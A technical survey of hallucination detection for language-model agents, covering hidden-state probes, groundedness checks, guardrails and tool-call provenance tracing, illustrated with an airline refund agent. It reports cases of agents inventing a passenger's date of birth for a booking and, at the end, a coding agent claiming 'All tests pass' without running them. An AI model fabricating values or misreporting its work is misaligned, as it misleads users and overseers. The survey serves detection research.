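Kossen and colleagues proposed a probe in 2024 that needs no true-or-false labels. The developer samples several answers to each training question, computes their semantic entropy, and trains the probe to predict that entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. The sampling happens only during training, so at runtime this probe takes no more compute than any other.

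A probe trained to imitate another measure is usually somewhat less accurate than that measure. On TriviaQA, for example, the probe in the previous section scored 0.745 and the measure scored 0.826. Such a probe will probably also miss errors that the model repeats, because it learns to give them the same low score as the measure does. A probe trained on labels for truth may catch them, because its training data can include such errors.

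### Detectors that read the text token by token

A separate model can also score the individual tokens that a language model writes. In *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors, called TokenHD, to read a finished solution to a mathematics problem and score each token. The detectors are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Four other language models marked the errors in about 49,000 training solutions by GPT-4o-mini, with the more reliable models given more weight. GPT-5 and o3 marked the errors in the test solutions.

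For wrong solutions, Min and colleagues report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall over tokens. For correct solutions, they report the share of tokens that the detector rightly leaves unflagged. On Math-500, a standard set of problems, the largest detector had an F1 of 0.65 and left 98.7% of the tokens in correct solutions unflagged. When prompted to find the errors, GPT-4.1 had an F1 of 0.47 and o4-mini, a reasoning model, had an F1 of 0.71.

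The 98.7% share doesn't show how many correct solutions a guardrail would block. A solution can run to hundreds of tokens, so a guardrail that blocks on a single flagged token could stop many correct solutions even if it flags only 1.3% of their tokens.

Min and colleagues write that performance scales consistently with model size. Their figures support this only weakly for F1, which rose by one to five points (out of 100) on four mathematics benchmarks as the detector became 13 times larger. Increasing the detector's size did more to reduce false alarms. On Math-500, the smallest detector flagged 5.2% of the tokens in correct solutions, and the largest flagged 1.3%.

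TokenHD transferred less well than the probes of Obeso and colleagues. Its 8B detector, trained on mathematics alone, scored an F1 of 0.49 and 0.41 on two programming benchmarks, and only 0.22 and 0.28 when Gemini 2.0 Flash had written the code. Adding programming examples to the training data raised the first two figures to 0.74 and 0.70, but the detector then also flagged more tokens in correct code. Adding Gemini's mathematics solutions raised F1 on Gemini's mathematics only from 0.41 to 0.42. The two projects differ in too many ways to say whether reading hidden states explains the difference in transfer.

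### Does more access to the model help?

OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues, sorts its 16 detectors by what they need from the model. Black-box detectors, such as SelfCheckGPT and stated confidence, use only text. Gray-box detectors, such as semantic entropy and P(True), also use token probabilities. White-box detectors use hidden states or other internal signals. Li and colleagues ran all 16 on 17 datasets and four models, two Llama and two Qwen3. The table gives the AUROC of the best detector of each type on two of those models.

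| Task | Llama-3.1-8B: black | gray | white | Qwen3-8B: black | gray | white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Answers from retrieved text | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Summarization | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Science problems | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
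| Programming | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| Tool calls | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Multilingual reading | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Li and colleagues conclude that more access to a model makes better detection possible but does not guarantee it. The second point is clearly right. On Llama-3.1-8B, white-box detectors' average scores across all datasets ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. The group's mean was 0.69, compared with 0.68 for each of the other two groups. On Llama-3.2-3B, the white-box group had the lowest mean.

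On all four models, the best white-box detector beat the best gray-box one by 0.04 to 0.07 on average, but access to the model's internals probably doesn't explain the gain. The best white-box detectors are classifiers that Li and colleagues trained on labeled examples from the benchmark itself, whereas none of the black-box or gray-box detectors had any training. EigenScore, a white-box detector that uses no labels, measures how much the hidden states vary across several answers. It averaged between 0.61 and 0.65, and the best gray-box detector beat it on every model.

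Training on labels isn't enough by itself either. The ICR Probe, which tracks how hidden states change from layer to layer, was trained on the same labels and never averaged above 0.61. A classifier trained on token probabilities would help separate the effect of access from the effect of training, but the benchmark doesn't include one. The benchmark also tested eight white-box detectors and only four black-box ones, counting two versions of SelfCheckGPT, so the white-box group had more chances to produce the top score.

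Two of Li and colleagues' results depend on how they implemented the methods. They trained the semantic entropy probe to predict hallucination labels instead of semantic entropy, so its average of 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B does not show how well the original method works. Semantic entropy itself had the lowest average of the gray-box detectors on all four models, and it scored 0.51, about chance, on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B. Obeso and colleagues got 0.85 with the same model on a different set of mathematics problems, but they had another model extract the final answer from each solution before clustering. Li and colleagues describe no such step, and without it, two correct solutions that are worded differently may not entail each other and so may land in separate clusters.

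The best result for white-box detectors is on tool calls, which matter most for an agent. In the test, the model only had to choose a tool and fill in its arguments for single requests, so the test is much simpler than a conversation with an airline passenger.

Li and colleagues also measured cost, using Llama-3.2-3B on up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Perplexity, a gray-box score based on the average token probability, took 4.5 seconds. SAPLMA, a small neural network that reads hidden states and one of the best detectors overall, took 4.6. Most methods that sample five more answers took about 435 to 445 seconds. (One sampling method is listed at 5.1 seconds, presumably because that figure leaves out generating the samples.)

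These small runs also suggest that the trained detectors do poorly with few labels. The benchmark's usual split leaves 60 of the 100 examples for training and about 20 for testing. In the cost comparison, SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.58, well below its scores in the full evaluation, while perplexity, which needs no training, scored 0.77. The test sets are too small for the exact scores to be reliable, but all five detectors trained on these labels did worse than perplexity. A developer with a few dozen labeled answers should probably start with token probabilities.

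### Closed models and company rules

A probe needs the model's hidden states, which companies that sell access to a model over the internet generally do not provide. An airline that uses such a model would have to rely on the provider to run the probe. Alternatively, it could pass the finished text through an open model and apply a probe to that model's hidden states, but a second model would then have to process every answer.

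Obeso and colleagues tested this second arrangement with all pairs of their five models. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than when a probe read text from its own model. This suggests that the probes mostly detect whether a statement looks false to a knowledgeable reader, and much less whether the model that wrote it was uncertain. Probes on larger models performed better, and all probes performed worse on text written by larger models. An airline that used a small open model to check a leading commercial one would therefore be in the least favorable position, and the test included no model larger than 70 billion parameters.

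The labels also limit what a probe can learn. Claude labeled entities by checking them against the web, which works for dates and court cases but not for a refund rule that exists only in an airline's internal policy. Obeso and colleagues add that many errors connect real things in a false way. A false claim such as "Economy tickets are refundable" contains no invented name or date for the probe to flag. Their method also does not target contradictions between an answer and a document given to the model. CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes for that purpose in 2024, on tasks such as summarization, but this requires training labels made by comparing answers with their source documents.

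## Checking an answer against its source documents

A groundedness check compares an answer with the documents and tool results the model received. It can check a claim about a refund rule that appears only in an airline's own policy, which a probe trained on web facts can't do. Much of the research concerns retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a document collection and adds the passages it finds to the model's prompt.

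### The four steps, worked on a refund answer

Suppose the airline's help page has three relevant passages:

- **A.** Passengers can cancel any booking for a refund within 24 hours of purchase.
- **B.** After 24 hours, passengers can cancel an economy ticket only if they have insurance or the airline has cancelled the flight.
- **C.** Refunds go to the original payment method.

The passenger who bought an economy ticket three days ago asks about a refund. The agent replies, "You can cancel an economy ticket for a refund within seven days of booking. The money goes back to your original payment method, and we will email you a confirmation."

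Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a check that would process this answer in four steps.

1. **Split the answer into claims.** A language model rewrites each sentence as one or more claims that make sense on their own. It has to keep numbers, negations and words such as "may", since "within seven days" is exactly what is wrong here. It doesn't see the help page, which could influence how it words the claims.
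2. **Go through the documents.** The software cuts the documents into chunks of 25 sentences. Each chunk shares ten sentences with the next, so that related sentences are less likely to end up apart. The check reads every chunk for every claim, while other systems save work by searching for the most relevant passages.
3. **Label each claim.** A decider, in this case a language model, labels the claim as supported, contradicted or not mentioned. A contradiction in any chunk outweighs support elsewhere, and support in one chunk outweighs silence in the others. The model then reads the full text and confirms or changes the label.
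4. **Combine the labels.** A single contradicted or unmentioned claim is enough to flag the whole answer.

| Claim | Relevant passage | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers can cancel an economy ticket for a refund within seven days of booking | B | Contradicted |
| The refund goes to the original payment method | C | Supported |
| The airline emails a confirmation | None | Not mentioned |

The answer fails because of the first claim. It would fail even without that claim, because no passage mentions an email, though the airline may well send one. Under this strict rule, false alarms add up in long answers, as they do when a guardrail blocks output over a single flagged token. A decider that wrongly flags 2% of good claims, independently of each other, will flag about a third of flawless answers that contain 20 claims.

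The full-text reading in step 3 is meant for claims that need evidence from several places. "Your ticket does not qualify for cancellation" is true, but confirming it requires passage B plus the purchase date, fare class and insurance status from the reservation. A check that read each piece separately would find no support for the claim. When Yu and colleagues added the full-text reading, however, the check flagged more answers overall. On one test set, recall rose from 0.66 to 0.72 with almost no loss of precision. On another, lower precision offset the gain in recall.

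A help page of 100 sentences makes six chunks, so checking the three claims takes 18 judgments, plus three on the full text. With GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, the whole procedure cost about one cent per answer.

### Three kinds of decider

The natural language inference models that compare sampled answers with each other can also judge whether a passage entails a claim, and they are small and fast. Vectara, which sells RAG software, offers a scorer of this type called HHEM. It can compare the full answer with the full documents and return a single score, but a low score doesn't show which sentence caused it.

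A token classifier reads the documents, the question and the answer as one sequence and scores every token of the answer. LettuceDetect, an open-source example, is a fine-tuned version of ModernBERT, a small model that reads text but does not generate it. It should flag "seven days" and "email you a confirmation" in the refund answer, but it would not show that the conflict is with passage B.

An LLM judge is given the documents and the answer and told to find unsupported statements. It can combine several passages, quote the one that conflicts with the answer and explain the conflict. It is the slowest and most expensive of the three methods, and its verdict depends on the prompt and the model. In Cherif's tests on small models, an LLM judge and a method that looked up evidence for each answer both gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to wrong ones, as semantic entropy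 did.

### RAGTruth and the measured error rates

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured these errors in *RAGTruth*, a collection of 17,790 answers from six models of the time. The models answered everyday questions from web passages, described businesses from structured data and summarized news. Two people independently marked the hallucinated words in each answer, and a third reviewed cases where they differed considerably. Hallucinations appeared in 43% of the answers, although every prompt included the relevant text. The models invented information much more often than they contradicted the text.

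In the first tests, GPT-4-turbo with a detection prompt caught 98% of the hallucinated answers, but only 47% of its flags were correct, giving it an F1 score of 0.63. A fine-tuned Llama-2-13B reached an F1 of 0.79. Niu and colleagues used the fine-tuned model to choose between answers from two weak models, accepting only answers in which it found no hallucination. People had marked hallucinations in 19% of the accepted answers, compared with 52% of answers chosen at random.

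Scores over the whole collection can be misleading. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that hallucination rates differ so much between the three tasks that a detector may learn to recognize the task instead of the hallucinations. The rate was 69% for business descriptions and about 30% for the other two tasks. A rule that flagged every business description and nothing else would have an F1 of 0.61 on the full collection, nearly as high as GPT-4-turbo's on the test set.

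In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using only the question-answering part of RAGTruth. They also built a second dataset, TRIVIA+, with documents of up to 94,000 characters and answers that several people labeled. The miss rates and false alarm rates below follow from the precision, recall and accuracy they report.

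| Detector | RAGTruth: misses | RAGTruth: false alarms | TRIVIA+: misses | TRIVIA+: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 14% | 21% | 18% | 29% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 30% | 9% | 23% | 30% |
| SelfCheckGPT (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 8% | 73% | 27% | 23% |

No detector had an F1 above 0.7 on either set. Giving the judge examples of its past mistakes did not help much, and optimizing its prompt automatically made it worse on both sets. Chen and colleagues deliberately made TRIVIA+ difficult by choosing questions on which a large model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The judge is also a 2024 model, so these figures probably understate what a current one can do.

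All detectors did worse on long documents. On TRIVIA+, the judge's F1 fell from 0.71 with under 1,000 characters of text to 0.62 with over 5,000, and the fine-tuned model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. An airline's full policy would be in the longer group.

Planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. On HaluEval, where GPT-3.5 wrote wrong answers on request, the same fine-tuning method reached an F1 of 0.996. High scores on planted errors are therefore poor evidence that a detector will catch an agent's own mistakes.

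### Errors that human annotators missed

The two annotators of RAGTruth agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of marked passages, but agreement doesn't show that they found everything. In 2025, the company Blue Guardrails released RAGTruth++, a set of new labels for 408 of the answers, which raised the number of marked passages from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then revised the labels for the full test set, including those 408 answers, to create RAGTruth-Enhance. They found 1.68 times as many hallucinated answers as the original annotators had.

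Many of the missed errors are small. One source reports that 100 people fell ill on a ship, 95 passengers and five crew members. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the annotators missed the error. If a detector had flagged this sentence, the flag would have counted as a false alarm. LLM judges therefore have low precision on the original labels partly because the annotators missed real errors.

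Yu and colleagues compared all three kinds of decider on the new labels.

| Decider | RAGTruth++: precision | RAGTruth++: recall | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision | RAGTruth-Enhance: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM (entailment) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| LettuceDetect (token classifier) | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o mini, one prompt | 0.86 | 0.63 | – | – |
| GPT-4o mini, claim by claim | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
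| GLM-4.7, claim by claim | 0.81 | 0.98 | 0.66 | 0.99 |

The small models rarely raise false alarms, but on RAGTruth++ they miss about three quarters of the hallucinated answers. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original labels, which leave many real errors unmarked, and this may explain some of the misses.

Yu and colleagues report that their claim-by-claim method improves F1 by 83% over the best competing detector on RAGTruth++ (0.776 against 0.424). Most of that gain seems to come from using a language model to judge the answer, since GPT-4o mini with a single prompt and no claim splitting had an F1 of 0.727. Splitting the answer into claims helped much more with locating the wrong words, raising F1 from 0.08 to 0.40. That matters to an airline that wants to remove one sentence and keep the rest.

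The results on RAGTruth++ are also more trustworthy than those on RAGTruth-Enhance, because outsiders made the labels. For RAGTruth-Enhance, an LLM-based tool flagged the answers where it disagreed with the old labels, and two of the paper's authors reviewed those answers. The RAGTruth-Enhance labels may therefore favor detectors that also use a language model.

To measure how large this effect can be, Chen and colleagues labeled TRIVIA+ answers with an LLM judge, then scored a slightly modified version of that judge. The modified judge's F1 was 0.93 against the original judge's labels and 0.69 against the human labels.

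Human annotators also make mistakes, especially with long documents. After two rounds of training, a single TRIVIA+ annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two annotators agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six labels per sentence. The LLM judge was right 75% of the time, close to a single annotator's accuracy, but it labeled whole answers rather than individual sentences.

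RAGTruth has gaps, but *CORTEX* (2026) describes it as the only public RAG collection with human labels detailed enough to test detectors token by token. RAGTruth's answers come from 2023 models, and newer models may make fewer and subtler mistakes.

### HaluGate: a filter, a detector and an explainer

In December 2025, vLLM, an open-source project for running language models, presented HaluGate. HaluGate uses the results of an agent's tool calls as the source text, so developers don't need to set up a separate document search. It runs three small ModernBERT classifiers in sequence.

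The first check uses only the user's message to determine whether the request calls for a factual answer. Requests that don't, such as one for a poem, skip the remaining checks. The second check is a token classifier in the style of LettuceDetect, which flags unsupported words in the answer. The third is an entailment model that compares each flagged passage with the source. It drops the flag if the source supports the passage, and otherwise reports whether the source contradicts the passage or just doesn't support it.

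In vLLM's example, a tool returns the Eiffel Tower's construction dates, 1887 to 1889, and its height, 330 meters. The model writes that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 meters tall. The detector flags "1950" and "500 meters", and the explainer labels both as contradictions. By default, HaluGate then attaches a warning for other software to read and lets the answer through, but a developer can set it to block the answer instead.

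The three classifiers add a median of 76 milliseconds, compared with two to five seconds for GPT-4 as a judge, by vLLM's estimate. The delay grows with the length of the source. The token classifier alone takes about 125 milliseconds on 4,000 tokens and 365 on 16,000.

All of HaluGate's figures come from its developers. The token classifier has an F1 of 0.59, and vLLM says it misses nearly half of hallucinations and that a third of its flags are wrong. According to vLLM, the explainer turns this "mediocre detector into an actionable system", but the announcement gives no score for the complete system. The explainer examines only what the token classifier has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but cannot catch hallucinations the classifier missed.

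The first classifier can cause further misses. It is 96.4% accurate on vLLM's own validation data, which contrasts trivia questions with stories and programming tasks. Customer service messages are harder to sort this way. "Please cancel my ticket" is not a factual question, but the agent's reply may state a refund rule. vLLM also claims that skipping non-factual requests makes the system 72.2% more efficient, but it estimates that about 35% of requests are non-factual, so skipping them can avoid only about 35% of the detector's runs.

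### OpenAI's check against a document store

OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* documents a guardrail that checks answers using an LLM judge with a search tool. The developer uploads reference documents to a store that the judge can search by meaning. The judge looks for evidence on each factual claim in an answer and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the answer contains a contradicted or unsupported claim. The guardrail acts if this confidence exceeds a threshold, and the documentation suggests starting at 0.7. If the judge's reply is malformed, the guardrail lets the answer through.

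OpenAI tested the check on 300 statements about Microsoft, Oracle and Ford, half of them false or unsupported, using the companies' financial filings as the reference documents. The default judge, gpt-4.1-mini, had an AUROC of 0.876 with a 3 MB store. At a threshold that caught 95% of the bad statements, 79% of its flags were correct, which means it also flagged about a quarter of the good statements.

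The test used several store sizes, adding unrelated financial documents to make the larger ones.

| Store size | AUROC, gpt-4.1-mini | AUROC, gpt-5-mini | AUROC, gpt-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB | 0.914 | 0.939 | 0.847 |
| 3 MB | 0.876 | 0.934 | 0.854 |
| 11 MB | 0.862 | 0.919 | 0.814 |
| 105 MB | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.866 |

OpenAI attributes the decline to the search step, which finds more text in a large store that resembles the claim but is irrelevant to it. According to OpenAI's documentation, the effect becomes less severe beyond 11 MB, but the default model's largest drop comes after that point. OpenAI also writes that gpt-5 gets significantly worse with larger stores, although gpt-5 scored best with the largest one. With only 300 statements, differences of a few hundredths could be chance. The default model's steady fall of 0.11 is less likely to be chance, and it suggests giving the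 check a small store of current policy documents.

The delay is a bigger obstacle to using this check in a conversation. With the 3 MB store, gpt-4.1-mini took a median of 7.1 seconds, and one check in 20 took more than 43 seconds. For gpt-5, the median was 34 seconds, and one check in 20 took almost nine minutes or longer. The default setting leaves out the judge's written reasons, which shortens the median by about 40%.

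OpenAI wrote the statements for the test and has published no results on errors that a model made on its own. The detectors that Chen and colleagues tested caught planted errors much more easily than real ones, so the check may well do worse on an agent's real answers.

### Translating the policy into logic

An LLM judge can misapply a rule with several conditions even when it has found the right passage. Some checks therefore translate the policy into formal logic and leave the reasoning to a solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical statements can all be true together. The airline's cancellation rule would look like this:

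may_cancel ⇔ (hours since booking < 24) or airline cancelled or business class or insured

The passenger booked the ticket 72 hours ago and the other three conditions are false, so may_cancel must be false. A language model translates the agent's answer into "may_cancel = true". The solver finds that this contradicts the other statements, so the check flags the answer. The solver always gives the same result for the same statements, and it can report which rule the answer broke.

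The weak point is translation, which happens twice. A language model translates the policy before deployment, when the airline's staff can review the result. A mistake in this translation affects every later check. If the model left out the insurance condition, for example, the solver would reject every correct answer to an insured passenger. The second translation, of the agent's answer, happens during each conversation, with no time for review. If the agent writes "that shouldn't be a problem", the translator has to determine whether this promises a refund.

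*Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) contrasts expressing policies as logic with the dominant approach of putting the policy text in a language model's prompt. *PL-Guard* (2026) uses a language model to translate a written policy into ProbLog, a logic language in which facts can have probabilities. The resulting rules refer to facts such as whether the user's request is harmful and whether the model refused it. A system that uses formal rules must still judge such facts from the text, and it can judge them incorrectly.

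*interwhen* (2026), which mainly concerns tool calls, has a language model translate each policy rule into a formal specification, then write code that checks the rule, then prove that the code matches the specification. Such a proof can't show that the specification captures what the policy's authors meant, because the model wrote the specification too.

Amazon sells a solver-based check called Automated Reasoning checks and advertises a verification accuracy of up to 99%. That figure is the vendor's own best case, and it doesn't separate missed errors from false alarms. The solver's reliability doesn't support the figure either, because the errors to worry about occur when text is translated into formal logic. Results from PL-Guard and interwhen would not be independent evidence for Amazon's claim, because they are different systems. An airline could get better evidence by having its staff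 label a few hundred of its agent's real answers and running the check on those.

### When the documents are wrong or incomplete

An agent that repeats an outdated help page will pass every check described here. Yu and colleagues accept this consequence of treating the supplied documents as the only authority. Someone at the airline therefore has to keep the documents current.

Incomplete search results can make the check reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one. If the search finds passage A but not passage B, a correct statement that insured passengers can cancel later will look unsupported. The search might also return the sentence "Passengers can cancel at any time for a full refund" without the heading "Business class" above it. An agent that repeats this sentence to the economy passenger would then pass the check.

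True statements that the documents don't contain also count as hallucinations under the strict definition. Niu and colleagues labeled them that way because a model's own knowledge may be out of date, but gave them an extra mark so that others could decide differently. An airline would probably want the strict definition for refund rules, but flagging a remark that Paris is in France would only annoy the passenger.

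The check can miss errors even when the right passage is available. Yu and colleagues found that their method can miss cases where the source describes something as possible and the answer presents it as fact. For example, "Passengers may be eligible for a refund" can become "you will get a refund," and a passenger could reasonably rely on the second statement. The method also tends to flag good answers when the documents contradict each other.

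## Finding fabricated facts inside an agent's steps

A value that an agent makes up in an early step may already be in an external database by the time the agent writes its final answer. Suppose a passenger asks an agent to book a flight for her brother but doesn't give his date of birth. The agent makes one up, 12 May 1984. The booking tool issues a ticket with that date and returns a confirmation, and the agent writes, "Your brother is booked on the 9:40 flight." A groundedness check would pass this answer because the tool result supports it. It would pass even if the answer repeated the invented date, because the date is in the confirmation.

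An agent that takes more steps has more chances to make such an error. If each step goes wrong with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 2% and n = 20, this is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33%.

This figure is only a rough guide because real errors are not independent. One false statement makes the next more likely within a long answer, and the same can happen from step to step. *Tracing the Cascade* (Feng, Miao et al., 2026) describes science agents that commit to a false premise, which later steps carry forward and amplify. At 2% per step, 20 steps contain 0.4 errors on average, but if errors always came in groups of four, only one 20-step trajectory in ten would contain any. Steps also differ in difficulty, since copying a reservation number is easier than working out a fare difference. Some errors also do no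 harm, since the booking system may reject a reservation number that doesn't exist and the agent may then look up the right one.

### Locating the responsible step

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find the step where a hallucination began. Its 693 trajectories came from seven agent frameworks and averaged 7.6 steps. The tasks covered general knowledge, science, mathematics, general assistance and tool use. In 443 of the trajectories, the agent reached a plausible but wrong result. *AgentHallu* counts any such result as a hallucination, so the term also covers skipping a necessary tool call or making an unnecessary one.

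The responsible step is the earliest one whose correction would have made the result right. To find it, one would in principle correct a step, let the agent continue from there and check the new result. In the airline example, the agent should have asked for the brother's date of birth instead of calling the booking tool, so the booking call is the responsible step.

Liu and colleagues report using human annotators, but no such reruns, to judge which step was responsible. The annotators had help from solutions and suggestions written by language models. They initially named the same step in 78% of cases and settled the rest by discussion.

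Feng and colleagues reran 141 failed attempts by an agent to answer questions about proteins. Their software replaced false claims with corrected ones and let the agent continue, and 65 of the attempts (46%) then ended with the right answer. The software could try several corrections on each attempt, and a rerun can also succeed by luck, so the corrected claim may not have been the cause in all 65.

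AgentHallu sorts hallucinations into five categories. The last column of the table gives the average accuracy of five proprietary models at finding the step responsible for a hallucination.

| Category | Cases | Example | Step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 67 | The agent's plan assumes that Elsevier published a certain paper | 26.9% |
| Retrieval | 82 | The agent trusts a search snippet that wrongly says Sweden won no bronze medals at the 1956 Summer Olympics | 34.6% |
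| Reasoning | 118 | The agent converts a correct decimal into the wrong fraction | 54.9% |
| Human interaction | 73 | The agent accepts a user's false claim that a bird is a king penguin | 47.9% |
| Tool use | 103 | The agent releases a car's brake pedal when the task doesn't call for it | 11.6% |

The best of the 13 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the responsible step in 41.1% of the hallucinated trajectories. The eight open models averaged 10.9%, barely above the 8.7% for random guessing.

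The 11.6% on tool use in the paper's abstract is the average of the five proprietary models, though the wording could suggest it is the best model's score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 14.6%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 19.4%, and GPT-5 scored 4.9%, which is below random guessing. Some of these failures are probably hallucinations that the model missed altogether, since a model that detects no hallucination in a trajectory names no step. Unclear labels are an unlikely explanation, because the annotators agreed more often on tool-use tasks (85%) than on any other kind. The detectors that Li and colleagues tested did much better on tool calls, but only for single requests.

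The responsible step was harder to find in longer trajectories. GPT-5 found it in 40.3% of trajectories with up to five steps and in 23.9% of those with eleven or more. Part of this drop is expected because longer trajectories have more steps to choose from.

AgentHallu is harder than ordinary traffic. To select difficult cases, Liu and colleagues had four language models judge every trajectory and removed those on which all four agreed. The four judges were also among the 13 models tested, so this filtering probably lowered their scores more than those of the others. All 13 models date from 2025 or earlier.

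*ReCast* (2026) reports results for a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on a different benchmark, AFTraj-2K, which covers agent failures in general. Luna found the responsible step about 54% of the time, and ReCast's own trained detector did so 84% of the time. The same detector scored only 36% and 27% on two parts of another benchmark. Scores therefore depend heavily on the test set, and Luna's 54% is weak evidence of how well it would do on AgentHallu.

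Liu and colleagues also tried a method closer to a runtime check, in which the model reads the trajectory one step at a time and stops at the first hallucination. This raised GPT-5's accuracy from 32.7% to 42.7%, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's result with the standard prompt, but used more than three times as many tokens. A guardrail built this way would still stop at the right step less than half the time. The accuracy figure also excludes correct trajectories, so it doesn't measure how often the guardrail would wrongly interrupt an agent.

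A runtime check can't apply AgentHallu's definition directly, because nobody knows the right result yet. The definition in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) is more practical because it compares each step with the evidence available at that point, the rules of the task and the agent's role. Each of the three checks below tests a small part of that comparison, and none requires a model to understand the whole trajectory.

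### Validating arguments against a schema

A tool's schema lists its arguments, their types, which ones are required and sometimes which values are allowed. Ordinary code can compare a call with the schema almost instantly. This check would reject a booking with no date of birth, or with "unknown" in the date field, but it would accept an invented date such as 12 May 1984.

A required field in a tool's schema may encourage the agent to make up a value. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, gives the model the schema and a separate instruction never to invent missing arguments, IDs or dates. A schema can't express that rule, and the model may not follow it when it is only an instruction in a prompt.

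Of AgentHallu's 103 tool-use cases, 36 involve incorrect arguments, and schema validation can catch those with a wrong type or a forbidden value. The other 67 are missing, unnecessary or conflicting calls, which validation misses because a schema describes only one call at a time. Validation also misses planning, retrieval, reasoning and human-interaction errors unless they produce a malformed argument.

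### Tracing an argument to its origin

A stricter rule requires every identifier in a tool call to appear in an earlier user message or tool result. If the rule also covers personal details, it blocks the booking, because no earlier message or result contains the date 12 May 1984. The check has to start with the agent's first call, because once the booking tool has returned the invented date, that date appears in a tool result and a second booking for the brother would pass.

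*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) describes software that looks for a value's origin in a fixed order. It first searches for an exact match in user messages and trusted constants, then in the fields of earlier tool results. If it finds none, it checks whether a reliable transformation of a known value could have produced the value. If the origin is still unclear, it treats arguments that carry authority as untrusted and asks a language model about the rest. If the model's reply is uncertain, the software also assigns a cautious label.

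A value can have a real origin and still be wrong. If a passenger has two bookings and the agent cancels the wrong one, the reservation number passes an origin check because the agent did look it up. *PACE* (2026) warns that identical strings can represent unrelated values, as when "2" is the number of bags in one place and the number of passengers in another. *Tokengeist* (2026) describes an agent that cancelled a flight because of an instruction that a later one had replaced.

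Correct values can also fail the check. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several kinds: defaults the user never mentioned, reformatted dates, inferred values, and values whose source the software has cut from the context to save space. An exact match would reject many of these, so a developer might ask a language model to judge the argument instead.

Ma and colleagues found much the same problem in such judges. They set each judge's threshold to accept 80% of correct values overall. On tasks with long tool results, the seven judges accepted correct values 56 to 81 percentage points less often when the source had been cut than when the value was in view. When the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value visible, all four judges tested tended to score the wrong value higher.

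To address this, Ma and colleagues have a second model read the full history and write down what each argument should be, without seeing the value the agent proposed. The judge then reads this note. Adding the note improved AUROC for all four judges on all three benchmarks, by 1 to 22 points out of 100. But the judges followed the note even when the researchers replaced the correct value in it with a wrong one, so a mistake by the second model can lead the judge to approve a bad call. The researchers did not test leading commercial models as judges.

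*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which uses a language model to trace arguments by meaning. For example, it can accept a payment of $1,700 when the user owes two months' rent at $850 a month. It also checks whether the tool suits the task and whether the user's request leaves room for a different action. The paper compares ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asks a model to judge the action, averaging results over 11 models.

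| | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| WorkBench: wrong actions missed | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| WorkBench: successful runs interrupted | 31.2% | 13.0% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: wrong actions missed | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Agent-SafetyBench: good runs interrupted | 10.9% | 14.5% |

In the Agent-SafetyBench cases, as with the brother's ticket, the agent acts without information it should have asked for. ProvenanceGuard missed very few of these cases, but the 34 good runs are too few to measure its false alarm rate well. On WorkBench, which has a broader mix of errors, its results depended heavily on the model. It missed 0.3% of wrong actions with Gemini 3 Flash and 51% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

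ProvenanceGuard also needs the agent's plan as input. The recorded runs contained no plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them from the actions. A real agent's plan may be less clear than these reconstructions, and the check may then do worse.

Tracing can catch AgentHallu's tool-use errors when an argument has an invented value, but exact matching can't catch missing or unnecessary calls. Tracing can also catch a planning error if the made-up fact becomes an argument, such as a search for "Elsevier" when the agent's plan assumed that publisher. ProvenanceGuard would allow that search because it checks only tools that change something. It also exempts text the agent is supposed to compose, so it would miss a false refund rule in the body of an email.

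Exact matching would also accept the Olympic snippet, which came from a tool result, and the king penguin, which came from a user. It is poorly suited to reasoning errors. It would reject the wrong fraction in AgentHallu's example, but it would also reject the right one, 243/625, if the value had appeared earlier only as a decimal.

### Comparing the agent's report with the tool log

The software that runs an agent's tools can log every call and its result. A check can then look in the log for each action the agent claims to have performed. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a coding agent that reported "All tests pass." Its log showed that it had searched the test files but never run them.

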